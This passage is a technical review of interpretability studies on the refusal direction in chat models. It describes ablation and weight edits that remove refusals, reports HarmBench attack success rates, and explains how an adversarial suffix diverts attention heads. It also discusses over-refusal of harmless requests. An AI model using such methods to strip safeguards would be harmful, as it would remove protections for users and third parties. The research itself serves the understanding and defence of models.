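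Suppose r̂ = (1, 0) and W has the rows (2, 1) and (0, 3). For the input (1, 1), W adds (3, 3) to the stream, and ablation turns this into (0, 3). The edit sets the top row of W to zero, so the edited matrix produces (0, 3) directly.

The equivalence fails if the model rescales a matrix's output before adding it to the stream. Young (2026) notes in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* that Gemma 2, Gemma 4 and the OLMo models do this, which lets part of the erased direction through. For example, the vector (1, −1) has no component along the diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2, but doubling its first entry gives (2, −1), which has a component of 0.71 along that direction.

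Because the change was built into the weights, Arditi and colleagues could run standard benchmarks on the altered models. Scores on tests of general knowledge, science questions and arithmetic mostly stayed within the margin of error. The clearest exception was Qwen 7B, which fell from 48.1 to 41.8 per cent on grade-school mathematics problems. But all 13 models did worse on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, by 1.0 to 5.9 percentage points. One question is why the government lies about UFOs being alien ships. The original Llama 3 8B disputed the premise, while the altered version speculated about national security and the risk of panic. Disputing a false premise is not a refusal to answer, so the direction seems to contribute to other kinds of resistance.

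### Models and prompts on which erasure does less

Arditi and colleagues also tested six of the altered models on 159 requests from HarmBench, a benchmark for comparing attacks. An attack succeeds when the model produces the harmful content. Under HarmBench's rules, each model runs with its default system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the conversation.

| Altered model | Attack success with default system prompt | Without system prompt |
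|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 6.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 4.4% | 62.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 14B | 84.3% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 72B | 78.0% | 79.2% |

The Llama 2 system prompt contains lengthy instructions to avoid harmful content, while Qwen's only describes the model as a helpful assistant. This doesn't explain the whole difference in attack success, because giving Qwen 7B the Llama 2 prompt lowered its rate only from 79.2 to 75.5 per cent. Across 12 system prompts, attack success averaged 30.0 per cent on Llama 2 7B (standard deviation 23.3 points) and 76.7 per cent on Qwen 7B (standard deviation 5.9 points).

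Llama 2 can evidently withhold harmful content without the erased direction when instructed to, perhaps by another route through the network. However, Arditi and colleagues extracted the Llama 2 vector using a template with no system prompt, and the best direction might be different with one. The figures also count harmful content, not refusals, so some of the failed attacks may have produced vague or harmless answers.

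Later models give mixed results too. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, made the weight edit at a single layer in three chat models. Refusal of harmful requests fell from 57.5 per cent to zero in OLMo-3-7B and from 100 per cent to zero in Qwen2.5-7B, but only from 90 to 47.5 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B. The smaller drop in Llama is probably due more to editing only one layer than to any peculiarity of the model, since erasing one direction at every layer removes nearly all of its refusals.

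GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, is a harder case for the single-direction account. Reblitz-Richardson found that erasing a direction taken from the end of the prompt reversed only 4 per cent of its refusals, and erasing one taken from the last token of the chain of thought reversed none. Erasing a direction averaged over the whole chain of thought removed 88 per cent, but only by making the output incoherent. Newer models are not always more resistant. Young compared five pairs of older and newer releases, and after direction-based removal the newer model in each pair kept from 1 point less to 37 points more refusal than the older one.

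In one of Reblitz-Richardson's tests, erasing the refusal direction from OLMo-3's activations at one layer, with the weights unchanged, increased refusal overall. Of 100 harmful requests, 33 went from answered to refused and 17 from refused to answered, while erasing random directions of the same length changed none. The refusal direction affected the outcome, but a projection of zero did not guarantee compliance. In some models, zero may lie on the refusal side of the boundary, which is one reason to move activations to the harmless average instead.

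### The same direction in other languages

In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a refusal direction extracted from English requests also affects refusal in other languages. They machine-translated harmful and harmless English requests into 13 other languages, which use seven scripts in total. They then ablated the English direction while models from the Yi, Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families processed 572 harmful requests in each language. Compliance rose substantially in every language and model, which suggests that the direction does not mainly reflect the English phrasing of harmful datasets.

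Erasing vectors derived from German, Chinese or Thai requests also raised compliance to around 90 per cent or more in nearly all the languages, in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. Adding the vectors reduced compliance across languages as well. The vectors from different languages were nearly parallel, so the experiment in effect found the same direction each time. This is good evidence against an explanation based on English vocabulary, although translated requests keep the content of the originals and some of their sentence structure.

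Yoruba was the exception. Before any intervention, Llama 3.1 8B answered 82.9 per cent of the harmful requests in Yoruba, against 1.9 per cent in English. Gemma 2 9B answered 57 per cent in Yoruba. This rose to 87 per cent when Wang and colleagues ablated the English refusal direction, and fell to 28 per cent when they added it. So the direction still affects refusal in Yoruba, but harmful requests in Yoruba seldom activate it strongly enough for the model to refuse.

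Wang and colleagues attribute such failures to weak separation between harmful and harmless requests outside English. They measured separation with the silhouette score, which is higher when groups are compact and far apart. In Llama 3.1 8B, English scored 0.50, and German, Thai and Chinese scored between 0.22 and 0.24. But Yoruba scored 0.32, well above German, even though the model answered only 3.5 per cent of harmful requests in German, so separation measured this way can't be the whole explanation. A group can be compact and distinct and still lie on the wrong side of the boundary, which the silhouette score does not take into account.

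They also plotted individual requests and found that the harmful ones the models answered lay between the refused harmful requests and the harmless ones. The dimmer and thermostat hypotheses predict that requests near the boundary will fall there. The switch hypothesis predicts fewer requests there, at least in later layers, where the model would already have moved activations to one side or the other.

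### Many small contributions

The vector that Arditi and colleagues chose for Llama 3 8B came from layer 12, but this doesn't mean that refusal is determined at that layer. An informal replication on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct compared three kinds of ablation on 100 harmful requests. Erasing layer 12's vector at every layer led to 97 answers. Erasing each layer's own vector also led to 97, and doing the same at every layer except 12 led to 98, so the ablation works without an edit at layer 12. This doesn't show that the model stores refusal in several independent copies, because erasing a similar vector at layer 13 also removes most of what layer 12 added.

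Layer 12's vector was more effective than the separate vectors. The difference again appears in the log-odds but not in the counts from greedy decoding, where all three versions look equally successful. The log-odds of refusal averaged −3.7 with layer 12's vector and about −1 with the separate vectors, or roughly a 2 per cent and a 27 per cent chance of refusal.

No single component of the network seems to produce the refusal direction. Kwon disabled each of the 336 attention heads (the parallel units that make up a layer's attention part) in Qwen2.5-1.5B, one at a time, and refusal never fell. Reblitz-Richardson traced which heads in OLMo-3 write the refusal signal at the end of the prompt. The largest contributor supplied 11.7 per cent of the attention heads' total, and it took 67 heads to reach 80 per cent. The MLPs supplied 38 per cent of the overall signal. A refusal direction is therefore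 something like a sum of small contributions from dozens of components. Removing any one component hardly changes the sum, whereas ablating the direction sets the whole sum to zero.

Arditi and colleagues looked at these contributions during an attack that appends a string of machine-generated gibberish to the request. They ran Qwen 1.8B on 128 harmful requests that it normally refused, first alone, then with the attack string, then with a random string of the same length. The cosine similarity with the refusal direction was high for the plain requests and stayed high with the random string, but the attack string lowered it to about the level of harmless requests.

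They then examined the eight attention heads that normally contribute most to the direction. These heads usually attend to the harmful request. When the attack string was present, they attended mostly to the string, and their contribution to the refusal direction fell sharply. This fits the finding in *Representation Engineering* that Vicuna's harmfulness direction kept working under a similar attack. But the analysis covers a single model and a single string, the only one of 100 that worked on a wide range of requests. It is also observational, so a stronger test would have been to force the heads to attend to the request again and check whether refusal returned.

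### "Necessary and sufficient"

Arditi and colleagues describe the direction as "both necessary and sufficient for refusal". The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the usual definitions of these terms. A component is necessary for a behaviour if removing it makes the behaviour disappear, and sufficient if the behaviour occurs when only that component is active.

The experiments support only a weaker sense in which the direction is sufficient and necessary for refusal. Adding the vector to a harmless request is enough to cause refusal, but the rest of the model is still running, including the later layers that turn a high projection into a refusal. Ablation removed most refusals in the settings that Arditi and colleagues first tested, but Llama 2 with its system prompt and GPT-OSS-20B can still fail to give harmful answers to harmful requests after erasure.

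Even if ablating the direction eliminated refusal completely, refusal would still depend on other parts of the model, such as those that process the request. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) use refusal as their worked example in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*. They argue that a successful intervention shows that changing the activations at that point changes refusal under the tested conditions, but not that the experimenter has found the refusal mechanism or that the result extends to new jailbreaks.

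Failed ablations can also mislead. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) compares them to two people who each throw a rock at a bottle. If either rock alone would break it, removing one thrower changes nothing, and an observer might conclude that this thrower's rock played no part. Kwon's null results for single heads and the failure on GPT-OSS-20B therefore don't show that those heads or the erased directions are irrelevant to refusal. Brain researchers had the same problem when they studied injuries. *How to Characterize the Function of a Brain Region* describes how they gave up hope of finding one necessary and sufficient area for each task, because different systems can produce the same behaviour.

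An intervention can also succeed through a mechanism that the model does not normally use. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) illustrates this with a model whose activations have three coordinates. Input A produces the activation (2, 0, 1), and input B produces (0, 0, 0). The output is the sum of the second and third coordinates, so it is 1 for A and 0 for B, and the difference comes entirely from the third coordinate. The direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2 does not involve that coordinate. Yet giving B the same projection onto v as A changes B's activation to (1, 1, 0) and its output to 1, while erasing v from A leaves (1, −1, 1) and changes its output to 0. Both interventions work only because they change the second coordinate, which is normally zero for both inputs.

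A difference-in-means vector is less prone to this problem. Here it would be (2, 0, 1), which includes the third coordinate and omits the second, where the two inputs don't differ. But the vector has this advantage only at the layer and token where the experimenter measured the difference, and Arditi and colleagues erased theirs at every layer and token. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) argues that researchers should disclose such assumptions, including that an intervention activates no dormant pathway and that an ablation removes everything the model represents about the concept.

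The experiments also do not establish that the direction represents refusal. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that it might represent harm or danger, or have no simple meaning. Their data give some reason to doubt the "refusal" label. They took the directions from four chat models and compared them with activations in the corresponding base models, which have not been trained to follow or refuse instructions. Base models do not refuse, yet their activations had high cosine similarity with the direction on harmful requests and low similarity on harmless ones, much as in the chat models. A direction that represented harm would produce this pattern, and so would one that reflected differences in vocabulary, which separate the two kinds of request even in an untrained network.

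In Llama-3.1-8B, the direction also affects moral judgment. When Reblitz-Richardson erased it, the model's accuracy at judging 48 short scenarios fell from 75 to 60 per cent, while random directions of the same length made almost no difference. Erasing it at half strength lowered accuracy by 8 points, although the model still refused 90 per cent of harmful requests. OLMo-3 and Qwen2.5-7B showed no such loss, so the direction may encode different information in different models.

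*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* shows that a behavior can depend on a part that does not represent that behavior. The experimenters removed a processor's transistors one at a time and checked which video games still started. Some removals disabled only one game. The transistors carry out simple operations such as addition, and that game happened to need an operation that the others did not, so it would be wrong to call any of them a "Donkey Kong transistor".

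Finally, none of these results show that the model has just two states. A gradual mechanism, a self-regulating one or a two-state switch could all produce the same drop from 95 to 1 per cent in Llama 3 8B. Distinguishing between them requires testing the same model at many intervention strengths.

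## Counting the directions that control refusal

Arditi and colleagues picked one vector for each model from a list of difference-in-means candidates, so their experiments couldn't show whether quite different vectors would also work. Researchers have since searched for such vectors and found many. They have also found models in which erasing one direction has little effect, and kinds of refusal that the usual direction does not control.

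### Searching by gradient descent

Experimenters compute a difference-in-means vector by comparing averages, and only afterwards check whether it controls refusal. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, instead specified two properties that a refusal direction should have and had a computer search for a vector with both. The first, monotonic scaling, means that the probability of refusal keeps rising as the experimenter adds more of the direction. The second, surgical ablation, means that erasing the direction makes the model answer harmful requests it used to refuse, without changing its behaviour on harmless requests.

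The search needs a single number to reduce, called a loss. Theirs is a weighted sum of three terms, with a, b and c as the weights:

L = a·L(ablation) + b·L(addition) + c·L(retain)

The ablation term is low when the model, with the direction erased, gives a high probability to an answer to a harmful request. The addition term is low when the model, with the direction added, gives a high probability to a refusal of a harmless request. The retain term compares the model's predictions on harmless requests with and without the erasure, and is zero when the two match. The search starts from a random vector. Each step calculates how a small change to each entry would affect the loss, adjusts the entries slightly to lower the loss, and rescales the vector to length one. The model's weights stay fixed throughout.

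The addition term uses only one strength, so the loss doesn't directly enforce monotonic scaling. Wollschläger and colleagues checked that property separately in Gemma 2 2B.

They ran the search on seven chat models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. The new directions suppressed refusal about as well as the difference-in-means directions. In Llama 3 8B, for example, the attack success rate was 80.3 per cent after ablating the new direction and 79.7 per cent after ablating the difference-in-means direction. But the new directions had milder side effects. Qwen2.5 14B scored 70.8 per cent on TruthfulQA before any change, 67.9 per cent after ablating the new direction and about 63 per cent after ablating the difference-in-means direction. So some of the damage to truthfulness that Arditi and colleagues observed came from their choice of vector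 and can be avoided when removing refusal.

### Cones of refusal directions

Wollschläger and colleagues then looked for whole regions of directions that have both properties. They searched for several vectors b₁, …, b_N at right angles to one another such that every combination

r = λ₁b₁ + … + λ_N b_N, with all λ ≥ 0 and at least one above zero,

controls refusal. Such a set is a refusal cone. With two vectors it is a quarter of a plane, and with three it is the space inside the corner of a room. The multipliers can't be negative because a negative multiple would push the model towards compliance. During the search, the computer averages the loss over random directions inside the cone and adds the loss on the vectors that form its edges, where control tends to fail first.

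To test a cone, Wollschläger and colleagues drew 256 random directions from it and erased each in turn. They found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tried. As the dimension grew, though, more of the sampled directions had little effect. This decline was marked at five dimensions in Gemma 2 2B, and it was milder in larger Qwen2.5 models than in smaller ones. They suggest that a wider residual stream has room for more directions that control refusal (the stream has 5,120 entries in Qwen2.5 14B and 1,536 in the 1.5B version). Nearly all directions still induced refusal when added, even in cones where erasing them no longer reliably suppressed it.

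A single mechanism can produce a refusal cone with several dimensions. In the earlier two-dimensional example, only the horizontal coordinate affected refusal, with the boundary at 2. The directions (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2 are perpendicular, and adding either one, or any mixture of them, raises the horizontal coordinate. Erasing the first from the harmful request at (2.6, 0.5) leaves (1.05, −1.05), and erasing the second leaves (1.55, 1.55). Both points are on the compliance side. This model therefore has a two-dimensional refusal cone, although only one coordinate affects refusal. With more dimensions, each edge of the cone would overlap less with that coordinate, so erasing it would have less effect, much as it did in the experiments.

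The right angles also come partly from the method, since Wollschläger and colleagues imposed them to stop the search from returning near-copies of one vector. *SOM Directions are Better than One* (2025) reports directions that are less spread out. It finds them with a self-organising map, which fits a grid of linked points to a cloud of data. Most are moderately similar to one another and close to the usual single direction, although a few pairs have a cosine similarity as low as 0.17.

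Some evidence suggests that directions in the same cone have different effects. For each harmful request to Gemma 2 2B, Wollschläger and colleagues tried several directions from a four-dimensional cone and kept the most successful. For comparison, they erased one fixed direction and sampled the same number of random replies. Varying the direction worked better with few attempts, so different directions probably succeed on somewhat different requests. The advantage disappeared with many attempts.

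### Right angles and independence

If two directions r and v are at right angles, erasing v from an activation leaves its projection onto r unchanged at that layer but can change it at later layers. Suppose v is the horizontal axis and r the vertical one, and the next layer adds half of the horizontal coordinate to the vertical. The activation (2.6, 0.5) then becomes (2.6, 1.8). If the experimenter first erases v, the layer receives (0, 0.5) and adds nothing, so the projection onto r is 0.5 instead of 1.8.

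Wollschläger and colleagues found the same effect in Gemma 2 2B. They searched for a refusal direction at right angles to the difference-in-means vector and measured both signals on 128 harmful requests. Erasing either direction weakened the other in later layers. They therefore proposed a stricter condition, representational independence. Two directions λ and μ are representationally independent over a set of layers if, at every one of those layers,

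cos(x, λ) = cos(x with μ erased, λ) and cos(x, μ) = cos(x with λ erased, μ).

The erased versions come from runs in which the experimenter removes the direction at every layer, so the condition also covers knock-on effects. In practice, the researchers added a fourth loss term that penalises any change in these cosine similarities.

They then searched for directions one at a time, requiring each to be independent of the difference-in-means vector and the directions already found. Several suppressed refusal more than random vectors did, but each new one tended to be weaker than the last. In Gemma 2 2B, even the first had an attack success rate of only about 36 per cent, less than half that of the difference-in-means vector.

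Erasing several of the independent directions together worked much better. Wollschläger and colleagues report this test only for Gemma 2 2B, where success rose with each added direction, passed the difference-in-means result at four, and then levelled off. Erasing difference-in-means vectors from several layers together brought no such gain. The researchers conclude that the independent directions correspond to distinct mechanisms.

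That conclusion goes further than the evidence. The effects of erasing the two diagonal directions in the example also add up. Erasing the first lowers the horizontal coordinate by 1.55, erasing the second lowers it by 1.05, and erasing both lowers it by 2.6. Erasing one leaves the projection onto the other unchanged. The definition uses cosine similarity, which would also barely change in a real activation, where thousands of other components make up most of the length. Several directions can therefore pass the test of independence and add to one another's effects while all acting on one quantity that later layers use. Wollschläger and colleagues also point out that they optimised every direction towards the same target replies, which may have kept the search from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

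### The smallest number that suffices

Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, define the steering dimensionality of a behaviour as the smallest number t such that a t-dimensional subspace can reliably control it. Each added dimension up to t should improve control, or at least not worsen it, and further dimensions should bring little or no gain. Adding to the model's activations along the subspace must induce the behaviour, and erasing the subspace from them must suppress it. A reply must also be coherent to count as a success, because a model that produces gibberish has stopped refusing too.

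The researchers tested subspaces of one, two, three and five dimensions in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B. One dimension was enough to control refusals of harmful requests in both models, and more than one direction worked. The researchers extracted candidate directions by clustering and by two related methods that find the main axes of variation. All three methods produced a working direction in Qwen, and two of them did in Llama.

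The first statement fails for some newer models. Winninger (2026), in *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP*, fitted a curved boundary between harmful and harmless activations and took the directions along which the classification changes fastest. Winninger then edited these directions out of the weights of four Qwen3 models, which write a chain of thought before they answer. The table gives the attack success rate on plain harmful requests, as judged by a separate model:

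| Model | Unedited | 1 direction erased | 3 erased | 5 erased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 20% | 73% | 72% | 94% |
| Qwen3 4B | 2% | 52% | 83% | 92% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0% | 20% | 62% | 73% |
| Qwen3 14B | 0% | 6% | 17% | 19% |

The difference-in-means vector did no better in the two larger models, at 7 and 6 per cent. Erasing up to ten random directions had no effect on either model, so general damage alone does not explain the gains in Qwen3 8B. In the 1.7B model, random erasure alone raised the rate from 22 to 45 per cent, which makes that model's figures harder to interpret.

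The additional directions pass only half of the usual test. When Winninger added each direction to harmless requests in Qwen3 8B, the main one caused refusals. The second caused some refusals but soon made the output meaningless, and the remaining three had little or no effect. Under the definitions used by Wollschläger and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues, most of the additional directions are not refusal directions. They may carry information that lets later layers still detect that a request is harmful after the main direction is removed.

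The chain of thought is another possible explanation. Winninger took the directions from the end of the prompt, before the model starts to reason. GPT-OSS-20B, another reasoning model, also kept nearly all its refusals when Reblitz-Richardson erased a direction from that position. A model that reconsiders the request while reasoning has more chances to refuse, which could look like extra dimensions in an experiment that counts only final answers. Winninger's results don't separate this from an effect of model size, because all four models reason.

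### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models also decline requests for reasons other than harm. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Faaiz Joad and colleagues compared 11 categories of refusal. Six concern safety or content policy, such as hate speech, help with crimes and unqualified professional advice. Two concern the model's limits, namely tasks it can't perform and questions that treat it as a person. Two more cover incomplete questions and questions with no determinate answer. The last comes from XSTest, the set with harmless prompts that sound alarming.

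For each category, the researchers computed a difference-in-means vector from 32 prompts that call for a refusal and 32 ordinary ones. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarity between two categories' vectors was typically 0.4 to 0.6. It was 0.92 for hate speech and help with crimes, while the vectors for general harmful requests and incomplete questions were nearly orthogonal, at 0.13. Sampling error can't explain these differences, because vectors from repeated samples of the same category had similarities of about 0.96 or more.

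Differences between datasets account for some of it. One safety category comes from CoCoNot, which also supplied the four non-safety categories, and its vector has similarities of 0.55 to 0.72 with theirs. The vector for general harmful requests, which come from WildGuardMix, has similarities of only 0.13 to 0.31 with the same four.

Despite these angles, steering strongly along any of the 11 vectors had nearly the same effect. Gemma refused at least 92 per cent of harmful requests and at least 93 per cent of harmless ones, whichever vector the researchers added. Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B behaved similarly, except that the vector for incomplete questions was much weaker in both. Some of this agreement is inevitable when a model refuses almost everything, but the trade-off between refusal and over-refusal also had a similar shape across the vectors at lower strengths.

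The reason the model gave for refusing depended on the vector. When the researchers steered Gemma along the vector for questions that treat it as a person, it refused to help rob an old lady, replying that it was an AI and could not act in the real world. With the vector for incomplete questions, it replied that it didn't understand. In a test on 25 harmful requests per vector, all the replies under the "person" vector cited the model's limits, and all those under the vector for inappropriate topics cited safety. The pattern was weaker in Llama, where safety was still the most common reason under the "person" vector.

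Erasure separated the categories more clearly. Joad and colleagues selected requests that Gemma refused, then erased one safety direction from the model. Gemma then refused at most 15 per cent of the requests in each safety category, but still refused 34 to 45 per cent in the four non-safety categories. After erasure, Llama refused 11 to 49 per cent in those four categories, and Qwen refused 15 to 47 per cent. The Llama and Qwen rates are harder to interpret because the requests were selected using Gemma's refusals rather than theirs.

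Vectors from single categories transferred poorly. In Gemma, none of the 11 reversed more than about 14 per cent of refusals on a test set that combined all the categories. Vectors built from a mixture of categories reversed 43 to 79 per cent on average, depending on how the researchers chose the prompts. This choice could make a large difference, since two vectors that both came from WildGuardMix reversed 76 and 2 per cent of refusals. A failed erasure may therefore reflect poorly chosen prompts rather than a separate mechanism.

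### A shared core with features for style

Joad and colleagues explain their results with a common core of refusal features, to which each category adds features of its own. An invented example with three coordinates shows how this can account for the results. The first coordinate is the core, and the other two are the styles of two different categories. If the categories' vectors are (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1), their cosine similarity is 0.5, in the middle of the typical range. Adding either vector raises the core by the same amount, so both cause refusal equally well but in different styles.

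Erasing the first vector from an activation of the second kind, (1, 0, 1), leaves (0.5, −0.5, 1). Half of the core remains, so the model may continue to refuse. Erasing the average of the two vectors, (1, 0.5, 0.5), from the same activation leaves (0, −0.5, 0.5), which has no core. The same simple structure thus produces moderate angles, nearly identical steering, incomplete transfer between categories and better transfer for a mixture.

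The direct evidence for this structure comes from sparse autoencoders. For each category, the researchers ranked features by how much more often each was active on refused requests than on ordinary requests the model answered. They averaged the directions of the top ten and added the result to the residual stream. This increased both refusal and over-refusal in Gemma, much as the original vectors had, while randomly chosen features had weaker and less regular effects.

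At layer 20 of Gemma, any two categories shared between 767 and 977 of their top 1,000 features, out of a dictionary of 16,384. A list of 1,000 probably includes many features with little connection to refusal, so the core may be smaller than the overlap suggests. Features outside the core included one for requests to transcribe audio and one for predictions about exact dates.

The feature names should be read with caution. A language model generated them from the prompts that activated each feature most strongly, and the names varied with the dataset those prompts came from. One feature's name referred to messages that could harm the public when the prompts came from the combined data, but to unsupported media formats when they came from requests beyond a model's abilities. The feature might represent something common to both, such as an instruction to produce a particular kind of content.

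### Mistaken refusals and refusals on command

Models sometimes refuse harmless requests by mistake, such as a request to judge the sentiment of a violent sentence. In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026) studied these mistaken refusals in Llama-3.1-8B across tasks that included translation, sentiment analysis and decoding ciphers. A single direction controlled refusal of harmful requests in general, and erasing it cut the refusal rate for those requests from 68 to 20 per cent. But the activations of mistakenly refused requests lay close to those of answered requests for the same task, and the direction between the two groups varied by task. Erasing the general direction reduced correct refusals more than mistaken ones. Interventions tailored to each task removed the mistaken refusals and preserved more of the correct ones.

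Maskey and colleagues also found that activations for mistaken refusals spread over more dimensions. This is weaker evidence than the angle between the directions for mistaken and ordinary refusals, because the mistakenly refused requests came from several tasks, which adds variation. In Gemma 2 9B, Joad and colleagues compared mistakenly refused harmless requests with answered ones, and the resulting vector had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 with the usual refusal direction. That direction comes from comparing requests that differ in both harmfulness and whether the model refuses them. If it mainly tracked refusal, the two vectors should have been much closer. Zhao and colleagues' separation of harmfulness from refusal would explain the low similarity.

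A model can also refuse because someone tells it to. Wang and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B harmless questions with an instruction to decline everything. They built subspaces for this behaviour by having a model write both refusals and answers to the same questions, then comparing the activations at the end of each reply. Even five-dimensional subspaces did not reliably control the behaviour. Erasing them did not suppress refusals in Llama, and in Qwen it changed the refusals but also made many replies incoherent. Intervening on the subspace for harmful requests did little to stop these refusals in either model.

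This doesn't rule out control by some other subspace of five or fewer dimensions. The activations came from the ends of replies, where the differences between a refusal and an answer may have little to do with what caused the model to produce one or the other. The instruction also stays in the context, where it can influence every new token. Stopping the model from obeying it might require disrupting the model's ability to follow instructions at all, which would fit the incoherent replies from Qwen.

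### Lack of knowledge

Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, reduced the problem of mismatched prompts by writing them in sets of four. The prompts in each set share a topic and a form of question, such as how to find a phone number. One asks about something fictional or otherwise unknowable, one asks about a real but sensitive target, and the other two are close variants that the model should answer. The researchers kept 213 sets on which all six of their models behaved as intended. The models were Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and a version of each trained further in both kinds of refusal.

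They subtracted the average activation on each answerable variant from that on its refused counterpart. The resulting directions for knowledge and safety had a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they were most similar. This is higher than most of the similarities that Joad and colleagues found between safety and non-safety categories, so mismatched prompts had probably made different kinds of refusal look more distinct than they are. However, some of the increase could arise because many of the unanswerable questions concern sensitive matters such as personal data, and may trigger safety refusals as well.

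The two kinds of refusal overlapped unevenly. A linear probe that Son and colleagues trained to tell safety refusals from answerable requests was right 80 to 86 per cent of the time on the knowledge questions. A probe trained on the knowledge questions was right only 58 to 63 per cent of the time on the safety ones, not far above chance. The researchers suggest that safety refusals depend mostly on a shared signal, while refusals for lack of knowledge also involve a separate assessment of whether the question has an answer.

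They describe the process as "commit-then-specify", in which the model first commits to refusing and later determines the grounds. As evidence, they found that a direction specific to knowledge refusals separated the two kinds of refusal sharply only in the last layers. In those layers, directions that promote words such as "illegal" and "privacy" also differed from directions that promote words of uncertainty. But the lopsided transfer between probes appeared in early layers and stayed stable, so the model represents some information about the grounds long before the last layers. The late layers may only turn this information into words. The order of the two steps is therefore less certain than the existence of a shared component.

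### What the counts mean for a switch

The claim that one direction is enough is about controlling refusal. It holds for harmful requests in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B, but fails for the directions Winninger tried in Qwen3 14B. The claim that many directions work is about how many vectors have enough influence on whether the model refuses, and a single underlying quantity can produce many such vectors. The claim that refusals differ in kind is about what accompanies the decision, including the reason the model gives.

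Different internal changes can also produce similar behaviour. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), two directions each turned a small model's wrong answers into refusals, and the resulting replies were indistinguishable. One direction moved the activations towards states like those of ordinary refusals, while the other produced states dominated by typical opening words.

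The claim about control bears more directly than the other two on whether refusal is a switch. The switch, thermostat and dimmer hypotheses all describe how refusal depends on some internal quantity, and a direction that suffices for control gives the experimenter a quantity to vary. That dependence could be smooth or abrupt regardless of the number of directions. The steady rise in success as Wollschläger and colleagues erased more directions doesn't point to a dimmer either, since each request may have changed abruptly from refusal to compliance at a different number of erased directions.

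If a single direction is not enough to control refusal in a model, an experiment that varies only one direction could mislead. Refusal might barely change because other directions sustain it, and the flat curve would look like the interior of a deep basin.

If refusing on legal grounds and pleading ignorance occupied separate basins, the model would have more than two stable states, counting compliance. The core shared by different kinds of refusal makes a single refusal state with several styles more plausible, but the evidence is indirect, because none of these experimenters disturbed the activations slightly and measured whether they returned.

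## Varying the strength of an intervention

Ablation tests one position along a direction, and steering at a single strength tests another. Repeating the steering at many strengths gives a dose-response curve, which shows how refusal changes between those positions. Of the tests that rely only on behaviour, this is the most direct way to distinguish a switch from a gradient. The dimmer hypothesis predicts a steady climb, while the thermostat and switch hypotheses predict an S-shaped curve.

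### Steep and gradual curves

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad and colleagues steered Gemma 2 9B along each of their 11 category directions at four strengths. At a strength of 30, they moved every activation 30 units along a direction of length one. At each strength they tested 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, and the classifier WildGuard labelled each reply as a refusal or an answer.

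Even at the lowest strength, Gemma refused 89 to 97 per cent of the harmful requests, which left little room for a further rise. The harmless requests show the shape of the curves better:

| Strength | Over-refusal, seven safety and content-policy directions | Over-refusal, four directions for unclear or impossible requests |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21–29% | 20–24% |
| 30 | 56–82% | 38–40% |
| 60 | 96–100% | 47–71% |
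| 100 | 98–100% | 88–97% |

The safety directions saturate by a strength of 60, while the others come close to saturation only at 100. Both groups could still work the same way. If all the directions act through a shared core, a direction at a wider angle to the core needs more strength to move an activation the same distance along the core, so its curve is a stretched copy of the steeper ones. The figures roughly fit this explanation, since the other directions at 60 resemble the safety directions at 30.

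The curves are less informative at very low strengths. In the plots, both refusal rates start at 50 per cent because the unsteered model refused half the requests in each group. Yet over-refusal at a strength of 10 was only 20 to 29 per cent. Weak steering toward refusal is unlikely to have roughly halved over-refusal, so the starting point and the later measurements may not be comparable.

Without steering, Llama 3 8B refused 26 per cent of the harmless requests. At a strength of 1 it refused 30 to 34 per cent, and at 2.5 it refused 70 to 100 per cent, depending on the direction. The thermostat and switch hypotheses predict this slow start followed by a steep climb, although there are no measurements between 1 and 2.5 to show how steep the climb was.

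The same strength can have different effects in different experiments. Joad and colleagues steered Gemma with directions built from sparse-autoencoder features, and they needed less strength when they applied the directions at a deeper layer or to more of the generated tokens. The shape of the curves hardly changed.

### The choice of zero

Plain steering adds the same amount to every activation, so where an activation ends up depends on where it started. Ablation moves all activations to the same position, but that position is zero, which has no special connection to harmless requests. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs Is an Affine Function*, proposed measuring from the harmless mean instead. An affine function is a linear function plus a constant, such as 4x − 8. With m for the mean activation on harmless requests, their corrected formula is

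x′ = x − (r̂·x) r̂ + (r̂·m) r̂ + s·r

The first two terms on the right are ordinary ablation. The third adds back the component along the direction that a typical harmless request has, and the last moves the activation a chosen distance toward the harmful mean. A strength of 0 therefore gives every activation the harmless mean's projection onto the direction, and a strength of 1 gives it the harmful mean's.

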